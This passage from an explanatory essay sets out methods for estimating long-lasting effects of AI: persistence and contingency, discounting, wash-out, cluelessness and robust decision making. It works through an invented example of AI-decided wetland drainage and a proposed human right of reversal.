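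*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the value of a lasting change into significance (its average value per unit of time), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (how far it depended on the event in question). An estimate for AI also needs the chance that the pathway starts.

Suppose councils in an invented country begin using AI to decide building applications. There is a 30% chance that the software will favour draining wetlands, which would leave the country with 1,000 fewer hectares of them. The share of this loss that would not have happened anyway is 40%, and the hazard rate is 0.2%. The expected loss is

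0.3 × 1,000 × 0.4 × 226 ≈ 27,000 hectare-years

At a hazard of 2%, it would be about 6,000.

The third number should cover the whole life of the effect. If developers would have drained the same land 30 years later without AI, AI is responsible only for the first 30 years, or about 29 of the 226 effect-years, which makes the share 13%. An analyst who has already added the chance of later drainage to the hazard rate should not subtract it again here.

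Multiplying averages can mislead when the inputs are linked. Suppose weak and strong AI are equally likely. Weak AI has a 10% chance of starting the pathway, and the loss would then be 200 hectares. Strong AI has a 50% chance, and the loss would be 1,800 hectares. The expected loss is 20 hectares with weak AI and 900 with strong AI, so the overall expected loss is their average, 460. Multiplying the average chance (30%) by the average loss (1,000 hectares) gives only 300.

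### Which input matters most

The ranges in this table are invented too. The third column shows how much the answer changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the answer | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pathway starts | 3% to 60% | 20-fold | Good for systems already in use; only arguments and forecasts for those that need AGI |
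| Size of the effect | 500 to 2,000 hectares | 4-fold | Measurements and physical calculations for some effects |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10% to 80% | 8-fold | Comparisons with similar places, which researchers have rarely made for AI |
| Hazard rate | 2% to 0.2% a year | 4.5-fold | Historical records of other causes, but none for AI |

The expected loss ranges from 75 hectare-years, with every input at its lowest value, to about 217,000, with every input at its highest. Any single figure quoted from such a calculation should come with the range. The calculation also shows where research would help. Comparing councils that use the software with similar ones that don't could narrow the ranges of the first three inputs within a decade.

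The ranking changes if the analyst wants to know how much of the effect remains in 2326, rather than the total over three centuries. At a hazard rate of 2%, 0.25% of the effect is likely to remain, compared with 55% at 0.2%. The hazard rate therefore changes the answer about 220-fold, far more than anything else in the table.

### Whether later effects should count for less

*Discounting* means giving later effects less weight. At 2% a year, a hectare lost in 2326 counts about 1/400 as much as one lost today. In the effect-years formula, the discount rate is added to the hazard rate.

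| Hazard rate | Effect-years without discounting | Effect-years with a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 226 | 45 |

Discounting removes most of the extra weight that an effect gains by lasting longer. Real estimates are just as sensitive to the discount rate. Rennert and colleagues put the social cost of carbon at $185 a tonne using a near-term rate of 2%, but at 3% it would be $80.

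Economists usually build the rate from two parts:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the weight an effect loses only because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 0.5%, *g* is 1.5% and η is 1, the discount rate is 2%.

Critics of pure time preference argue that people should not count for less because they are born later. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice ethically indefensible in 1928. Defenders answer that people are impatient, and that without it the present generation might have to make enormous sacrifices for later generations. A small δ can also stand for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, but an analyst who has already included that chance in the hazard rate would be counting it twice.

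The growth argument for discounting works better for money than for wetlands. A person who is twice as rich gets less from an extra pound, but not necessarily less from a marsh, and may value the marsh more if most others have gone. Very fast growth makes the problem worse. If incomes doubled every two years and η were 1, damage ten years away would count for about a thirtieth of the same damage today. The formula would then give little weight to most of the harm from an industrial explosion, just when that harm was becoming enormous.

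A third approach uses a discount rate that declines over time, because nobody knows the right rate. As Tarsney notes, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that might be right as the period lengthens, just as it does with uncertain hazard rates. If 1% and 3% are equally likely, the effective rate is 1.95% over ten years but only 1.23% over 300. Britain's Treasury adopted a declining schedule in 2003, starting at 3.5% and falling in steps to 1% after 300 years. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about growth, but it can't settle whether pure time preference is fair.

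An analyst should therefore present the result with and without discounting. For ecological losses, the undiscounted result is easier to defend because it shows how many hectares are lost and for how long, and leaves readers to judge how much the loss matters.

### Whether effects wash out

A common objection to estimates like these is that the effects of almost everything people do eventually *wash out*, meaning that the world ends up as it would have been anyway. Tarsney tests this idea by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction would, on a deliberately pessimistic assumption, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion.

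After that, each year brings some chance of a *nullifying event*, such as humanity dying out anyway or another civilisation taking its place, so the predictable benefit of the spending declines exponentially.

If people stay on Earth, reducing extinction risk does more good only if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below about one in 80 million. If they settle other stars, the threshold is about one in 7,400, because the amount at stake keeps growing. The first threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If the money bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in survival, and the yearly value of life on Earth grew to 100 times as much, the threshold would rise to 0.6%.

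Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future survives the objection, but may rest on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. A 300-year estimate largely avoids this problem because it counts no effect for more than 300 years. Cutting the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% a year raises the total effect over that period only 2.7-fold. The same cut raises the total tenfold in Tarsney's Earth-bound model, and a tenfold cut can raise it 10,000-fold in the space-settlement model.

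In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill replies to the objection. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. An effect will wash out unless it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts, and makes the future predictably better or worse. He thinks institutions enforced by AGI could meet all three conditions. Tarsney is more doubtful about institutions in general, because later generations can undo a reform or might have introduced it anyway.

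Some effects can last three centuries even without AGI. The soil under the French forest still carries traces of Roman farms, and an extinct snail species will not return. Most effects of AI will probably fade by 2326, so an analyst should first look for those that could last.

### When nobody knows whether an effect is good

Even a lasting effect may have further consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and those children will affect the world for as long as it lasts. Such effects don't fade over time, and they don't neatly cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to move further from zero as the number of steps grows.

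Greaves argues that this *simple cluelessness* need not trouble decision-makers. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual consequences won't.

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to deal with. It arises when each side has good but very different reasons behind it and there is no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change population size, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad.

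AI that raises farm yields presents a similar problem. It could free land for forests, or make food so cheap that people farm more. Suppose the first outcome would add 100 square kilometres of forest and the second would destroy 150. If *p* is the chance of the first, the expected change is

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

The expected change is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. If an analyst can say only that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, the expected change is between −50 and +50, and calculating it to more decimal places won't narrow that range.

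Greaves considers representing such a state of mind with a set of probabilities. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set, so a government could adopt the technology or refuse it. Under a restrictive rule, an act is impermissible if some alternative is better according to at least one probability in the set, so both adopting and refusing would be wrong. The restrictive rule can't guide the government here, because it has to do one or the other.

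One reply, which Greaves thinks may be right, is that people should settle on their best probability and act on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disagrees, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Neither view removes the practical difficulty in the farm example. But a government could make the harmful outcome less likely, whatever *p* was at the start, by protecting the spared land in law.

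### Testing a policy against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for RAND, developed this way of thinking into a method called *robust decision making*. They looked for policies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. The method has five steps:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
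2. Run each policy through a large number of futures on a computer.
3. Find the futures where a policy has high *regret*, the gap between its result and that of the best available policy in the same future.
4. Revise the policy and test it again.
5. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different choice.

Their demonstration covered economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. It used a simple model with 43 uncertain inputs and two regions, a rich North and a poorer South. Pollution above a certain level damaged the environment, but nobody in the model could know that level in advance.

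The first 16 strategies tested each sped up the shift to cleaner production by a fixed amount, and all of them failed in many futures. A modest effort was too weak if the economy grew much faster than technology improved, while a crash programme wasted money if the problem would have gone away without it.

The next strategy required emissions to stop growing by 2010. In its worst future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting this milestone wrecked the economy there. Lempert and colleagues added a *safety valve*, which relaxed the milestone whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of output. This version had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

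They calculated that policymakers should keep the safety valve unless they thought each of those 51 failing futures was almost ten times as likely as each of the others. At ten to one, the failing futures would have a combined probability of about 19%. They didn't estimate the actual probability, but people who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether it is above or below 19%.

### A right to reverse AI's decisions

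The same approach can test a policy on AI. Suppose a country lets AI decide applications to drain wetlands, and is considering giving residents the right to have a panel of people reverse any decision. The table compares four policies by the share of the wetland left after 300 years. The figures are based on invented yearly losses. For example, losing 0.1% a year leaves 74% of the wetland, and losing 0.5% a year leaves 22%.

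| Future | No right | Simple right | Right with a waiting rule | Waiting rule with emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves harmful projects and staff keep their skills | 22% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| AI approves harmful projects and staff lose their skills | 22% | 26% | 64% | 64% |
| Very fast growth swamps the panel with cases | 0.2% | 0.8% | 55% | 47% |
| AI protects the wetland and developers use the panel against it | 86% | 35% | 74% | 74% |
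| Rising seas require urgent work to save the wetland | 74% | 74% | 30% | 64% |
| Highest regret, in percentage points | 55 | 54 | 44 | 12 |

The simple right works well in the first future but does little if nobody on the panel can judge a drainage plan, or if diggers arrive before the panel meets. The right can even do harm, because developers can use it to overturn a refusal.

To address these failures, the third policy bans draining land until the panel has ruled, requires staff to decide a sample of cases without AI every year, and requires two rulings ten years apart to overturn a refusal. But the delays prevent urgent repairs to a sea wall, so the fourth policy lets emergency work begin at once if builders can later undo it. Developers exploit this loophole when growth is very fast, but the change greatly reduces the worst regret.

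If AI protects the wetland better than people do, the fourth policy still does slightly worse than having no right at all. If the first and fourth futures were the only possible ones, the country should give up the right only if it thought the fourth was more than about four times as likely as the first.

The country doesn't have to settle every detail now. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend policies with built-in mechanisms for changing with the circumstances. A *signpost* is a measurement that tells people when to make such a change. This policy could have four:

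| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's results in the yearly test without AI | Fewer than 80% of decisions are sound | Stop delegating new kinds of decision and retrain staff |
| Waiting time for a ruling | More than 90 days | Accept no new applications until the backlog clears |
| Wetland area | A fall of more than 2% within ten years | Halt all drainage until a public review |
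| Use of the emergency exception | More than 5% of projects | Narrow the exception |

The responses are best fixed in advance, because a government that depends on the developers' taxes may find reasons to ignore a warning. Signposts for permanent losses also have to come early enough to prevent some of the loss.

### How the choice of futures can decide the answer

A fair objection to robust decision making is that it hides judgements about probability in the choice of futures. Lempert and colleagues began with 5,000 sampled futures and dropped 2,729 because the population in 2050 looked implausible, which amounts to giving those futures a probability of zero. They then treated the failing futures as equally likely when choosing the best alternative to the safety valve. Their measures of success also included a 2% discount rate, so they had partly settled the dispute over discounting before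 the first run.

The wetland table has the same weakness. If it left out the last future, the emergency exception would look like a pointless loophole. The table also measures success only by wetland area, and a farmer could reasonably ask why it leaves out harvests.

Small sets of scenarios make this problem worse. Lempert and colleagues tested a modest policy against three well-known scenarios for the century. It did well in all three but failed badly when they changed one only slightly.

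In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) chose the themes for four AI scenarios by searching a database of academic papers. Their search terms included "economy" and "policy" but nothing about ecosystems, and they selected education, renewable energy and finance as themes. They modelled growth with curves that always level off, so no number of simulation runs could have produced an industrial explosion.

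Running more futures helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Analysts can't estimate extinctions with a model that leaves out wildlife, even if they run it a million times. They can reduce the problem by publishing the futures they dropped and repeating the test with different measures of success. They can also invite opponents of a policy to add futures they think would make it fail. Similarly, Lempert and colleagues asked co-workers to stand in for different interest groups and invent surprises. For an AI policy, the people invited should include ecologists and residents as well as the companies that build the systems.
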